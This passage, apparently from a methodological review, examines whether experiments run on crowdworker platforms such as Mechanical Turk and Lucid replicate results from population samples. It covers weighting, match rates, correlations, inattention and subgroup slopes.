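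Religion and ideology strongly predict attitudes toward same-sex marriage, but few of the variables that surveys usually record predict moral concern for robots, so researchers have little with which to adjust the samples. In the AI comparison, neither sample was random, and part of the unexplained gap may come from peculiarities of the commercial panels.

Comparisons with official figures suggest that weighting usually leaves some error. Pew Research Center (2023) compared weighted survey estimates with reliable US government data on 28 variables, covering topics such as voting, health and family life. The average error was twice as large in opt-in samples as in panels recruited at random. Langer (2026), a pollster, cited several earlier comparisons with similar results. Weighting by sex or race may also rely partly on false answers. In the comparison of nine samples, some familiar patterns,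 such as men's greater support for Donald Trump, appeared only in the more representative samples, possibly because some people on the other platforms misreport who they are.

The usual weights also don't adjust for people's experience with surveys. Chandler and colleagues asked people about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Some read that they could turn it onto another track, where it would kill one person, and others that they could stop it by pushing a bystander in front of it.

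| Willing to sacrifice one person to save five | Turning the trolley | Pushing a bystander | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 78.2% | 30.5% | 47.7 |
| Prime Panels respondents | 89.3% | 31.4% | 57.9 |
| Workers who had not seen the dilemma before | 85.5% | 34.4% | 51.1 |

The two samples differed by 11 points on turning the trolley and by 1 point on pushing the bystander, so the size of this shift varied even between two conditions of the same experiment. Adjusting for age, education, marital status and race increased the gap between the two samples' effects from 0.80 to 0.95 in log-odds. But 61 percent of the workers had met the dilemma in an earlier study, compared with 11 percent of the Prime Panels respondents, and when Chandler and colleagues left those workers out, the gap fell to 0.48. They describe the difference as having disappeared, which is a little strong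 because only 173 workers remained and the confidence interval ran from well below zero to 1.36. Still, familiarity probably explains a good part of the gap.

### Whether the liberals and conservatives on a platform are typical

The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how political identity affects reasoning. Kahan objected that Mechanical Turk "grossly underrepresents" conservatives and was therefore unsuitable for research on how liberals and conservatives think. If the conservatives who do join are typical of conservatives generally, a researcher can easily correct the shortage by recruiting more of them or giving them more weight. If they are unusual, neither remedy is enough, as with the religious workers in the earlier example, too few of whom were devout.

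In *Are Samples Drawn from Mechanical Turk Valid for Research on Political Ideology?*, Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner (2015) compared a large Mechanical Turk sample with two national samples, one surveyed online and the other face to face. The same personality traits and values separated liberals from conservatives in all three samples, with only minor variation in strength. However, liberals on Mechanical Turk held more typically liberal values and attitudes than liberals in the national samples. Conservatives on Mechanical Turk, the group Kahan worried about, differed less from their national counterparts.

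This is good evidence for differences between liberals and conservatives, but weaker evidence for averages. If a platform's liberals are more liberal than liberals in general, weighting the sample to match the population's share of liberals still leaves its average answer too far left.

The comparison of nine samples, which used data from seven or more years later, found that Republicans' answers were further from the ANES than other respondents' on every platform, especially on gun control. The two findings are compatible because Clifford and colleagues examined what divides the two camps, while the newer study added up how far each camp's answers were from the benchmark. Republicans are also scarce on most of these platforms, and small groups produce noisier averages, which inflates this total. But if the discrepancy is real, giving a platform's Republicans extra weight to correct for their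 scarcity could make an estimate of public opinion on gun control worse.

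## The first replications of classic experiments on Mechanical Turk

Surveys of crowdworkers' traits and opinions cannot show whether an experiment would give the same result with them as with other people. Researchers began to test this directly in late 2009. That November, Decision Science News' *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk meets classic JDM experiments* published an announcement from Gabriele Paolacci of the University of Venice, who was repeating classic experiments on judgment and decision making (JDM) with Mechanical Turk workers. Soon afterwards, according to Decision Science News' *How to run experiments on Mechanical Turk*, the psychologist Steven Pinker presented Mechanical Turk data in a keynote lecture to JDM researchers. By October 2011, Berinsky and colleagues found 769 social science articles on Google Scholar that mentioned Mechanical Turk.

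Crowdworkers were even cheaper than students, who typically cost $5 to $10 each. Berinsky and colleagues paid 55 cents per person for a five-minute survey, including Amazon's fee. For shorter surveys that paid 25 cents, they could recruit 200 workers in a day.

For most experimenters, the alternative to crowdworkers was a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach, such as students or passers-by, rather than a population sample. Berinsky and colleagues found 44 articles in three leading political science journals from January 2005 to June 2010 that reported experiments only on Americans, and more than half used convenience samples. Many researchers therefore wanted to know whether crowdworkers were as good as students, and the earliest replications mostly addressed that question.

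### Three judgment problems in three samples

In *Running experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Paolacci, Chandler and Ipeirotis (2010) gave the same questionnaire to 131 US workers, 141 students at a Midwestern university and 137 visitors to online discussion boards. The workers earned 10 cents each.

In one problem, respondents read about a doctor's decision to operate and rated its quality on a seven-point scale. Some read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. People tend to rate the decision higher after a success, even though the doctor could not have known the outcome.

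| Average rating of the decision | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 5.93 | 5.13 | 0.80 |
| Students | 5.63 | 4.86 | 0.77 |
| Discussion board visitors | 5.73 | 4.93 | 0.80 |

The workers rated the decision higher than the students did, by 0.30 after a success and 0.27 after a failure. Because these gaps are almost equal, the difference between the two conditions was nearly the same in both groups.

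Another problem describes a woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. It was chosen by 72 percent of workers, 78 percent of students and 64 percent of discussion board visitors. Everyone read the same version, so these figures show how common the error was in each sample, not a difference between experimental conditions. The rates differed by up to 14 points, which could be due to chance.

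The third was the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1981. Respondents read that a disease will probably kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme will save 200 people for certain, while the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the other, 400 people will die for certain under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The two versions describe the same outcomes, but people usually prefer the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

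Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The online laboratory*, also gave workers this problem, with 213 respondents, and Berinsky and colleagues did so with 450. The table gives the percentage who chose the certain programme.

| Sample | Lives saved | Deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) | 72 | 22 | 50 |
| Students, Paolacci and colleagues | 72 | 32 | 40 |
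| Discussion boards, Paolacci and colleagues | 76 | 37 | 39 |
| Mechanical Turk, Paolacci and colleagues | 82 | 45 | 38 |
| Mechanical Turk, Berinsky and colleagues | 74 | 38 | 36 |
| Mechanical Turk, Horton and colleagues | 69 | 41 | 28 |

In all six samples, most people chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and most chose the risky one when they read about deaths. The size of the effect was less stable. It was 50 points in 1981 and 28 points in Horton and colleagues' sample, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the students in 2010 also showed a smaller effect than the students in 1981, so the platform may not be the cause. Later studies found that the effect's size also varied between platforms.

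Paolacci and colleagues emphasised that the effect was exactly the same in their three samples, at 0.39 on a standardised scale. They had too little data to establish such a close match. The published percentages and test statistic imply that they analysed the answers of only 72 workers, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 38-point effect runs from about 17 to 58 points.

About 115 of the 131 workers finished the survey and passed an attention check, which asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. The researchers then excluded anyone who reported having done the task before, which probably accounts for most of the other 43 missing workers. So even in spring 2010, more than a third of the workers who finished and passed the check may already have seen the disease problem.

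### Cooperation and religious texts

Horton and colleagues also compared 155 workers with 30 people in a laboratory at Harvard, using the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. On Mechanical Turk, each player received 70 cents if both cooperated and 30 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player received a dollar and the other received nothing, so defecting paid more whatever the other player did. The laboratory payments were ten times as large.

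In the laboratory, 37 percent cooperated, compared with 47 percent on Mechanical Turk. Among the 74 workers who correctly answered five questions about the payments, 39 percent did. Horton and colleagues describe this as close quantitative agreement, but with only 30 people in the laboratory, the true rate there could easily have been between 20 and 54 percent. They asked only the workers the comprehension questions, so they could not remove confused players from the laboratory sample. Their figures imply that about 54 percent of the other 81 workers cooperated, close to the rate expected if people chose at random. Because the game had only one version, the study compares only cooperation rates and cannot show whether a treatment would work equally well in both places.

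In their next experiment, 169 workers read either a Bible passage about charity or a passage about three species of fish before playing a similar game. The Bible passage had no clear effect on cooperation overall. It increased cooperation among workers who reported an experience that convinced them of God's existence, and may have reduced cooperation among the others.

This pattern is uncertain because each subgroup had so few people. If it is real, religious experience is a moderator, and a secular crowdworker sample would understate the passage's average effect on the public. Horton and colleagues counted the result as a successful replication because it fitted their prediction and showed that a text could influence workers' choices. They had no population sample to check the average effect against, and earlier studies of religious texts and cooperation had produced mixed results.

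They also ran an experiment on the platform that would have been hard to run in a laboratory. They hired 302 workers to transcribe a paragraph, then offered them a randomly chosen sum to transcribe another. To the workers, this looked like an ordinary job offer. Of those offered 1 cent, 48 percent accepted, compared with 92 percent of those offered 25 cents. The result fits the economic prediction that higher pay attracts more work, but the experiment did not compare these workers with any other group.

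### Welfare, risk and the first comparisons with the public

Berinsky and colleagues went further by repeating two experiments that other researchers had first run on population samples. One came from the General Social Survey, a long-running face-to-face survey of a population sample of US adults. It asks some people whether the country spends too much or too little on "welfare" and asks others the same question about "assistance to the poor". Policy experts regard these as the same thing, but Rasinski (1989) found that far more people wanted to increase spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare".

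| Percentage who said too little was being spent | "Welfare" | "Assistance to the poor" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, 1984–86 | 20–25 | 63–65 | about 40 |
| General Social Survey, 2010 | 24 | 68 | 44 |
| Mechanical Turk, 2010 | 17 | 55 | 38 |

The workers were less likely than the public to want more spending under both wordings, by 7 and 13 points, even though they were more liberal on average. The wording still had a similar effect in both groups. The 38-point effect among the workers is within the range of 28 to 50 points that the General Social Survey has recorded over the years, and with only 329 workers, chance could explain the difference from the 2010 figure.

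The other experiment came from Kam and Simas (2010), who gave a modified disease problem to 752 members of KnowledgePanel. They also measured risk acceptance, or willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Berinsky and colleagues used the same materials with 699 workers. Both teams analysed the choices with a probit model, which treats each choice as the result of an underlying inclination that varies between people with a standard deviation of 1. Each coefficient is the amount by which a factor shifts that inclination towards the risky programme.

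| Probit coefficient (standard error) | Population sample | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about deaths instead of lives saved | 1.07 (0.10) | 1.18 (0.10) |
| Highest instead of lowest risk acceptance | 0.52 (0.31) | 0.76 (0.29) |

For someone in the middle of the risk scale, the model's coefficients imply that reading about deaths raised the chance of choosing the risky programme from about 33 to 73 percent in the population sample and from about 25 to 69 percent among the workers. The workers were more cautious under both wordings, but the effect was similar in size. None of the differences between the two samples' coefficients was statistically significant.

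Kam and Simas also tested whether the wording had a different effect on people who were more willing to take risks. Neither sample showed a clear difference, but the estimates were 0.02 and −0.45, with standard errors of about 0.6, so the two samples could differ on this point by more than the whole effect of the wording without either team detecting it. The evidence that the average effect matched is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the effect varied between people in the same way.

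Weinberg, Freese and McElhattan (2014), in *Comparing Data Characteristics and Results of an Online Factorial Survey*, ran three vignette experiments on both KnowledgePanel and Mechanical Turk. A vignette is a short description of a hypothetical person or situation. In a factorial survey, researchers randomly vary several of its details at once. For example, a story about a tenant who owes rent could vary the tenant's age, the amount owed and the reason for the debt. Researchers can then compare answers across versions to estimate the separate effect of each detail, so one survey can test many effects, including subtle ones.

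The two samples differed most in age, but their experimental results were very similar, and became more similar when Weinberg and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences. This suggests, unless the change was due to chance, that some effects varied with age or another demographic trait, but not enough to make the unadjusted results very different. The crowdworkers also did slightly better on indicators of data quality, which is evidence against the worry that badly paid volunteers answer carelessly.

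### Why famous effects are a weak test of a platform

Berinsky and colleagues concluded that Mechanical Turk workers were "no worse than convenience samples used by other researchers in political science". Their evidence supports this modest claim. Strange and colleagues say that other researchers have often cited the study to justify using the platform. However, the study doesn't show that effects found on Mechanical Turk generally hold for the public.

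Mullinix and colleagues point out that the early comparisons covered few experiments and a narrow range of topics, mainly question wording and framing. Three successes out of three are weak evidence about experiments in general. Even if half of all experiments gave different results on crowdworkers, a researcher who picked three at random would see all three succeed one time in eight. The researchers who ran the early comparisons also chose experiments that were already well known rather than picking at random.

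An effect usually becomes well known because it is large and researchers keep finding it in different groups. Most people therefore probably respond to it in a similar way, and such effects carry over to almost any sample. Strange and colleagues later repeated all three of Berinsky and colleagues' experiments on the unpaid volunteers at their online laboratory and found the same effects. Reproducing these effects shows that people on a platform read the questions and answer them sensibly, but it is weak evidence that results will carry over for a new treatment that might work mainly on older or religious people.

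A large effect can also remain statistically significant when a crowdworker sample seriously distorts its size. If the welfare wording had moved crowdworkers by 19 points instead of the 38 observed in the actual experiment, the effect would still have been nearly four standard errors from zero with 329 workers. The experiment would easily have produced a significant result in the expected direction, and a researcher who counted that as a successful replication would miss that the platform had halved the effect. For a treatment that moves the public by only 4 points, halving the effect could make it undetectable.

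Famous experiments are also the ones that experienced participants are most likely to recognise. Berinsky and colleagues found little sign in early 2010 that workers were being overused. Of the 1,574 workers across seven of their studies, 70 percent took part in only one and 2 percent in five or more, and the welfare and disease effects were similar among frequent participants and the rest. But workers who took part in only one of these studies may have seen the disease problem in another team's survey, as many of Paolacci and colleagues' workers apparently had. Berinsky and colleagues warned that overuse could become a bigger problem as more researchers used the platform.

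Mullinix and colleagues also object that researchers often collected the data from different samples far apart in time. The 2010 General Social Survey largely removes this problem for the welfare experiment, although its respondents spoke to an interviewer while the workers read the question on a screen. Berinsky and colleagues' study has no similarly recent comparison for the disease problem. The effect was 14 points smaller among their workers than among the 1981 students, and it is unclear how much of that difference is due to the platform and how much to the three decades between the studies.

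## Large paired replications of average effects

To find out how often effects replicate, researchers had to repeat many experiments, including obscure ones and ones that had found no effect. Mullinix and colleagues repeated 20 TESS experiments on Mechanical Turk, and *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* reports a similar project with 12 studies. In both projects, effects found in the population samples usually appeared among the workers too, and no effect was significant in opposite directions in the two samples. The results can look more or less similar depending on the measure used.

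### Three framing experiments on five samples

The rally experiment was one of three that Mullinix and colleagues ran in late 2012. All three tested framing, the theory that people's opinions change when a message emphasises one aspect of an issue. In another, some respondents read how much student debt Americans owed, while others read that repaying a loan is the borrower's personal responsibility. All then said whether they supported forgiving student debt. The last was about the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Some respondents read an argument that immigrants burden society before giving their opinion of the proposal.

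Besides the population sample and the Mechanical Turk workers, the researchers recruited three other groups using social scientists' usual methods. University staff took part in person for $15, and undergraduates received course credit. Voters leaving polling places in Evanston, Illinois, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, filled in a paper form for $5.

The workers, staff and students matched the population sample in all three experiments, with significant effects that went in the same direction and did not differ significantly in size. The voters matched only on student debt. The free-speech argument had no clear effect on their tolerance of the rally, probably because they were already very tolerant without it, which left little room for an increase. Mullinix and colleagues suggest that having just voted may have made the voters more tolerant, but they had no firm explanation for the mismatch on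 the DREAM Act.

The student debt experiment shows that "not significantly different" is a loose standard. The argument shifted the undergraduates' answers by 0.18 and the voters' by 0.10, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.02. Neither effect differed significantly from the one in the population sample, but they differed from each other by about twice the standard error of the difference. The argument may well have affected the undergraduates almost twice as strongly as the voters.

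### Twenty TESS experiments on Mechanical Turk

For their larger study, Mullinix and colleagues selected 20 experiments from the TESS archive. Random selection would have been ideal but was impractical. They excluded experiments with more than 4,000 respondents, those too complex for their survey software, those meant for one group (such as Democrats or parents), and those whose effects probably depended on when they were run. The remaining 20 covered subjects such as home foreclosures, medical errors, the interrogation of terrorism suspects and smallpox vaccination. Eight came from political science or public policy, six from sociology and three from psychology.

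The researchers did not require the original experiments to have found a significant effect. Experiments selected for having significant effects have probably overestimated them, so replications would tend to find smaller effects regardless of who took part.

More than 9,500 different workers took part, and they saw the same wording as the population samples in almost the same format. For each experiment, the researchers compared the control group's answers to the first question after the treatment with those of the first treatment group. Sixteen experiments also had a second treatment group.

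| | First treatment | Second treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects compared | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Significant in the same direction in both samples, or in neither | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| Significant in only one sample | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Significant in opposite directions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Significantly different in size | 4 | 0 | 4 |

By the usual count, 29 of the 36 effects (80.6 percent) matched. The last row reports a separate test of whether the effect among the workers differed from the effect in the population sample by more than chance would explain. Four pairs failed this test, which is not many, since about two of the 36 would fail at the 5 percent level even if every true effect were the same in both samples.

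Different experiments fail under the two measures. Of the seven effects that were significant in only one sample, six did not differ significantly in size between the samples. Four effects did differ significantly in size, but three of them count as matches in the table.

Mullinix and colleagues found no consistent tendency for either sample to produce larger effects. Among the four effects that differed in size, the workers' effect was larger than the population sample's in two experiments and smaller in one. In the fourth, the workers showed a significant effect and the population sample did not.

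Weighting the workers to match the US population on sex, age, race, education and region removed two of the seven mismatches but widened the gap between the samples in two other experiments. If the mismatches had come mainly from the workers' age or education, weighting should have helped more.

### Forty pairs of effects and three fresh population samples

The political scientist Alexander Coppock ran the other large project and reported it in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*. Coppock repeated five studies from the published literature and seven from TESS, none of which Mullinix and colleagues had repeated. Most tested attempts to change opinions on policies such as gun control, the death penalty or free trade, which typically moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations.

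In 2015 Coppock repeated all 12 studies on Mechanical Turk and three of them on new TESS samples too, for a total of 15 replications, the number in the published abstract. Another version of the abstract, on Coppock's website, refers to 12 experiments, which are the original studies.

Several studies had more than one treatment or outcome, so there were 40 pairs of effects to compare. Coppock put them on a common scale by dividing each outcome by its standard deviation in the original control group. Of the 25 effects that were significant in the original studies, 18 were also significant among the workers, each in the same direction as the original. Of the 15 that were not significant originally, 11 were not significant among the workers either. The match rate was therefore 29 out of 40, or 72.5 percent.

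Coppock preferred to measure the match by the correlation between the original effects and the effects among crowdworkers, which was 0.85. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.75 for Mullinix and colleagues' experiments, but only 0.41 in a smaller comparison by Krupnikov and Levine (2014), who used treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others.

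The original samples were surveyed between 1998 and 2013, and not all of them represented the whole country. One consisted of Kansans in 1999 and another of white residents of the Minneapolis area in 1998. Differences between their results and those of Mechanical Turk workers in 2015 could therefore come from time or place. Coppock also repeated three of the studies, covering ten effects, on new population samples, which helps separate the influence of time from that of the choice of sample.

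| Estimates compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk in 2015 and the original population samples | 0.90 |
| Mechanical Turk in 2015 and the fresh population samples in 2015 | 0.96 |
| Fresh population samples in 2015 and the original population samples | 0.85 |

The effects found among workers correlated more closely with those in the 2015 public sample than the 2015 effects did with those in the public samples from 2003 to 2012. This fits the idea that the passage of several years can change results at least as much as using volunteers instead of a random sample. But ten effects are too few to rank the correlations. Even if the ten pairs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would overlap, running from about 0.84 to 0.99 for the highest correlation and from about 0.47 to 0.96 for the lowest.

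Both projects had a much higher success rate than the Open Science Collaboration (2015), which repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed between a third and a half of them, depending on the measure. Coppock suggests that the choice of studies partly explains the difference. The original studies had fairly precise estimates, and reviewers had examined the TESS designs before data collection. An average published survey experiment might replicate less often, on any kind of sample.

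### Why counting significant results misleads

An effect is statistically significant if it is larger than chance alone would easily produce. A study's power is its probability of finding a significant effect when a real effect exists. Small studies have low power, which distorts any count of how many results match across samples.

Suppose that a treatment has exactly the same effect on crowdworkers as on the public, and that each study has power *p*. Both studies find a significant effect with probability *p*², and neither does with probability (1 − *p*)². The expected match rate is the sum of the two. (This ignores the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.)

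| Power of each study | Both significant | Neither significant | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 82% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |

Even if effects were identical in the two populations, studies with 80 percent power, which researchers usually consider adequate, would produce a match rate of only 68 percent. The rates of 72.5 and 80.6 percent are therefore compatible with identical effects. But studies so small that they almost never detect anything can also produce a match rate of 82 percent. In Coppock's extreme example, with 1 percent power, nearly all pairs would match because nearly all results would be insignificant.

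Some replication projects instead test whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95 percent confidence interval. This test has a similar flaw, because a smaller replication has a wider interval, which is more likely to contain the original estimate.

Mullinix and colleagues tested the difference between the two effects, which is at least the right comparison. That test is also lenient when samples are small, so it helps to report how large the difference could be. In the rally experiment, the effects were 0.15 and 0.17, and the published standard errors give a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of about −0.07 to 0.11. The argument could therefore have moved the workers by 0.11 more than it moved the public, which is most of the size of the effect, even though the two estimates are nearly identical.

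### Why a high correlation does not show that effects are equal

Correlating the effects from the two samples avoids the arbitrary line between significant and insignificant results. A high positive correlation means that treatments with larger effects in one sample tend to have larger effects in the other. The effects can still differ in size, because multiplying every effect in one sample by a positive number or adding a fixed amount to each leaves the correlation unchanged.

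The table gives the effects of four imaginary treatments on the public, in percentage points, and three possible sets of results for crowdworkers.

| | A | B | C | D | Correlation with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10 | 20 | −10 | −20 | |
| Workers respond half as strongly | 5 | 10 | −5 | −10 | 1.0 |
| Every effect is 5 points higher among workers | 15 | 25 | −5 | −15 | 1.0 |
| Workers respond most to the weaker treatments | 20 | 10 | −20 | −10 | 0.8 |

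A researcher using the first set of workers would underestimate every effect by half, yet the correlation is perfect. In the last row, the workers' results are wrong about which treatments are stronger, but the correlation is still 0.8 because every effect has the right direction. If the researcher rewords the questions for C and D so that agreement means the opposite, all the effects become positive and the correlation falls to −1. Coppock's 40 estimates also included effects in both directions, so agreement on direction contributed to the correlation of 0.85.

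The chance error in every estimate, by contrast, tends to lower the correlation, so Coppock thinks 0.85 probably underestimates the correlation between the true effects.

*The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic* (Peyton, Huber and Coppock, 2022) reports that the median effect in Coppock's Mechanical Turk replications was 66 percent of the original. Ranked by effect size, the treatments were in roughly the same order in the replications as in the original studies.

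That does not prove that workers respond less than the public, because published estimates tend to be too large. Suppose a treatment moves everyone by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 200 people in each of two groups. Their estimates will have a standard error of about 0.1, so only those above 0.196 will be significant. If journals publish only significant results, the published estimates will average about 0.28. Replications will average 0.2, or about 72 percent of the published figure, even with the same kind of sample.

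Mullinix and colleagues' results support this explanation. They did not require the original effects to be statistically significant, and they found no general tendency for effects to be smaller on Mechanical Turk. The correlation is evidence about the order of the effects, so a researcher who needs to know their size still has to compare sizes directly, using the average difference or ratio between the two samples.

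### The same effects on Lucid

Mechanical Turk workers might have matched the public for reasons specific to that platform. So Coppock and McClellan (2019), in *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, ran five experiments in March 2016 with 3,504 people on Lucid, a platform that fills demographic quotas.

Lucid respondents were closer to the 2012 ANES than Mechanical Turk workers were on nine of 11 demographic measures, six of them significantly, according to a later correction. They also took far fewer surveys, reporting an average of about four a month.

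Four of the five experiments gave results similar to earlier ones. The welfare and disease wordings again had their usual effects, and the disease effect again did not clearly vary with people's willingness to take risks. In the free trade experiment, reading that economists almost unanimously favour free trade raised support for it, while reading about its harm to the economy and jobs lowered support, as in the original population sample and on Mechanical Turk.

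The size of the disease effect differed substantially among Lucid, Mechanical Turk and the original student sample. The fifth experiment, on correcting a false rumour about the 2010 health care law, did not match the original result. No effect was significant in the opposite direction.

Only three of these experiments had a population sample for comparison. The original respondents were students in the disease problem and volunteers from another online panel in the rumour experiment. The results are still useful because Lucid and Mechanical Turk attracted different people, with different amounts of survey experience. If the Mechanical Turk results had depended on young, liberal, experienced respondents, the effects should have changed more on Lucid.

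Coppock and McClellan argue that a researcher testing a theory should ask whether it applies to the people in the sample. They think comparing the sample's effect with the public's is often the wrong test. A study of how English newspaper articles change opinions would be pointless with people who read only French, but most theories about Americans should apply to Americans on Lucid. This is a reasonable defence of testing theories on volunteers, but it is less helpful for estimating how many members of the public a message would persuade. Coppock and McClellan themselves advise against using such samples to estimate public opinion.

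### Smaller effects during the pandemic

Between March and July 2020, Peyton and colleagues used Lucid to run 33 replications of 12 earlier experiments, with a new sample of about 1,000 people each week. The experiments included the welfare and disease experiments and one from moral psychology, in which people judge a harmful side effect to be more intentional than a helpful one. Peyton and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the pandemic had changed how people respond to experimental treatments.

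They judged each replication by the direction and significance of its effects. For two experiments that had originally found no effect, finding none again counted as a success. By this standard, 10 of the 12 experiments replicated, one partly replicated and one failed.

Comparing effect sizes gives a less favourable result. In one experiment, people chose between hypothetical immigrants whose characteristics varied at random. This experiment produced 41 effects, and the table separates it from the other 11 experiments. The last row uses the numbers from a corrigendum to the article (2022), and the 48 percent comes from *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*, which corrects the published figure of 49.

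| | Immigrant experiment | Other 11 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Effects compared | 41 | 28 |
| Same direction as earlier estimates | 41 | 24 |
| Average size of those effects, relative to earlier estimates | 87% | 48% |
| Significantly different from earlier estimates | 12 | 14 |

The direction of effects was much easier to predict than their size. Peyton and colleagues report that effects averaged 73 percent of their earlier size, but that average weights each effect equally, and 41 of the 65 effects came from the immigrant experiment. In the other 11 experiments, the effects that kept their direction were about half as large as before, and half of all the effects compared had changed significantly.

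Inattention is the most likely explanation. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading the treatment can't respond to it, so if only 70 percent of a sample reads the text, the average effect is 0.7 times the effect on those who read it. In other surveys on Lucid during the same months, about 70 percent of respondents passed attention checks. Dividing 73 percent by 0.7 gives 104 percent, so this amount of inattention could account for the overall shortfall if everyone in the earlier samples had paid attention.

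Peyton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier samples were not fully attentive either, which weakens the explanation. It also works less well for the 11 experiments other than the one on immigrants. Dividing 48 percent by 0.7 gives only 69 percent, which leaves almost a third of the original effect unexplained. The usual exaggeration in published estimates may account for some of the rest, but Peyton and colleagues doubt this is the main reason, because other researchers had already repeated most of these experiments and found larger effects than theirs.

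Some direct evidence points to inattention. In an experiment meant to change trust in government, the treatment raised trust by 0.39 standard deviations among respondents who passed an attention check beforehand. Among those who failed, the estimate was 0.08, not significantly different from zero. Only 19 percent passed, compared with 87 percent of Mechanical Turk workers who took the same check in 2017. Many people were apparently reaching Lucid's surveys through mobile games. In a later survey that October, 38 percent of those who said they had come from a game passed an easy check, compared with 82 percent of the others.

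These samples matched the census on basic demographics, but matching does not correct for careless answers. Peyton and colleagues recommend checking attention before the treatment, because a check afterwards can bias the comparison. Removing everyone who fails can also make the sample less representative, since attentive people may differ from the public in other ways.

Carelessness probably did little harm in the earlier paired replications. In the two experiments where Mullinix and colleagues could check, the workers answered questions about the material correctly more often than the population sample did. But the Mechanical Turk data in both large projects date from 2015 or earlier. Coppock and McClellan describe the discovery in late 2018 that many responses on the platform were fraudulent or came from bots. Bots that answer at random would shrink an effect, as careless workers would.

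The good match on Mechanical Turk in 2015 is therefore weak evidence about the size of effects on Prolific or any other platform in 2026. The Lucid replications suggest that most well-established effects keep the same direction on a different platform several years later, but they compared new volunteers with older estimates, so they can't fully separate the effect of the platform from that of the period. Coppock avoided this problem with three fresh population samples, running the same experiment on volunteers and the public in the same year.

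## Whether effects within subgroups also match

The average effect of a treatment can match across two samples because most people respond alike, or because people respond differently in ways unrelated to who joins a platform. Coppock and colleagues compared effects within subgroups, such as liberals or people over 60, to find out which. If responses vary with these traits, some subgroups should show larger effects than others, and they should be the same subgroups in both samples. They found little variation between subgroups and concluded that people mostly respond alike. This is good evidence against large differences in response, but many of the subgroups were too small to reveal moderate ones.

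### Splitting 27 experiments into 16 subgroups

Coppock and colleagues used 27 experiments from the two large replication projects. They divided respondents into 16 subgroups: three each for age, education, ideology and party (Democrat, Independent or Republican), and two each for gender and race (white or nonwhite). Some experiments had not recorded every trait, which left 393 pairs of subgroup effects to compare.

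The article reports 101,745 survey responses. That figure counts many people more than once, because one survey often included several experiments. According to the *Errata* to the article (2026), the analyses used 69,599 observations, and the published estimates do not change.

In 59 of the 393 pairs, or 15 percent, the effect among crowdworkers differed significantly from the effect in the population sample. No pair had significant effects in opposite directions. If the true effects were identical, chance would produce a significant difference in about 20 pairs, so some of the true effects differed.

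Many of these 59 differences have little to do with subgroups, because a single difference in an experiment's average effect can produce differences in many subgroups at once. In an experiment on home foreclosures, the treatment moved the crowdworkers' answers by about 0.77 standard deviations on average and the population sample's by about 0.40. The effect was larger among the crowdworkers in all 13 subgroups with data, and the published estimates imply that eight of those differences were significant.

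### Fitting a line when both estimates contain error

Coppock and colleagues preferred to measure the match with the slope of a line. To compare effects among women, for example, they plotted one point per experiment, with the effect among female crowdworkers on the horizontal axis and the effect among women in the population sample on the vertical axis. If the two effects were equal in every experiment, the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1.

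Ordinary regression would underestimate the slope because it doesn't account for error in the horizontal values. Chance makes some estimates from the crowdworker sample too low and others too high, which spreads the points out horizontally and flattens the fitted line. Suppose the true effects of a set of treatments are the same in both samples and have a standard deviation of 0.3, while each estimate has a standard error of 0.15. The slope would then average about 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.15²) = 0.8 instead of 1.

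Deming regression, a type of errors-in-variables regression, allows for error in both variables. For any candidate line, it moves each point horizontally and vertically onto the line. Each move adds a penalty, which is smaller when the estimate in that direction has a larger standard error. The regression picks the line with the lowest total penalty, so imprecise estimates have little influence on the result.

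The slopes for all 16 subgroups were positive and ranged from 0.71 to 1.01. The table gives some of them.

| Subgroup | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.71 | 0.37 to 1.05 |
| Moderates | 1.01 | 0.49 to 1.53 |
| Conservatives | 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| Aged 18 to 39 | 0.82 | 0.51 to 1.12 |
| Aged 60 or over | 0.95 | 0.61 to 1.29 |
| Men | 0.87 | 0.49 to 1.25 |
| Women | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.20 |

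The workers' effects are on the horizontal axis, so a slope below 1 means that effects varied less in the population sample than among the workers. With a slope of 0.71, if one treatment moved liberal workers by 0.10 standard deviations more than another did, it would move liberals in the population sample by 0.07 more. If the line passes close to the origin, effects in the population sample were about 70 percent as large as among the workers, so a researcher relying on liberal workers would overestimate the effects on liberals in the population.

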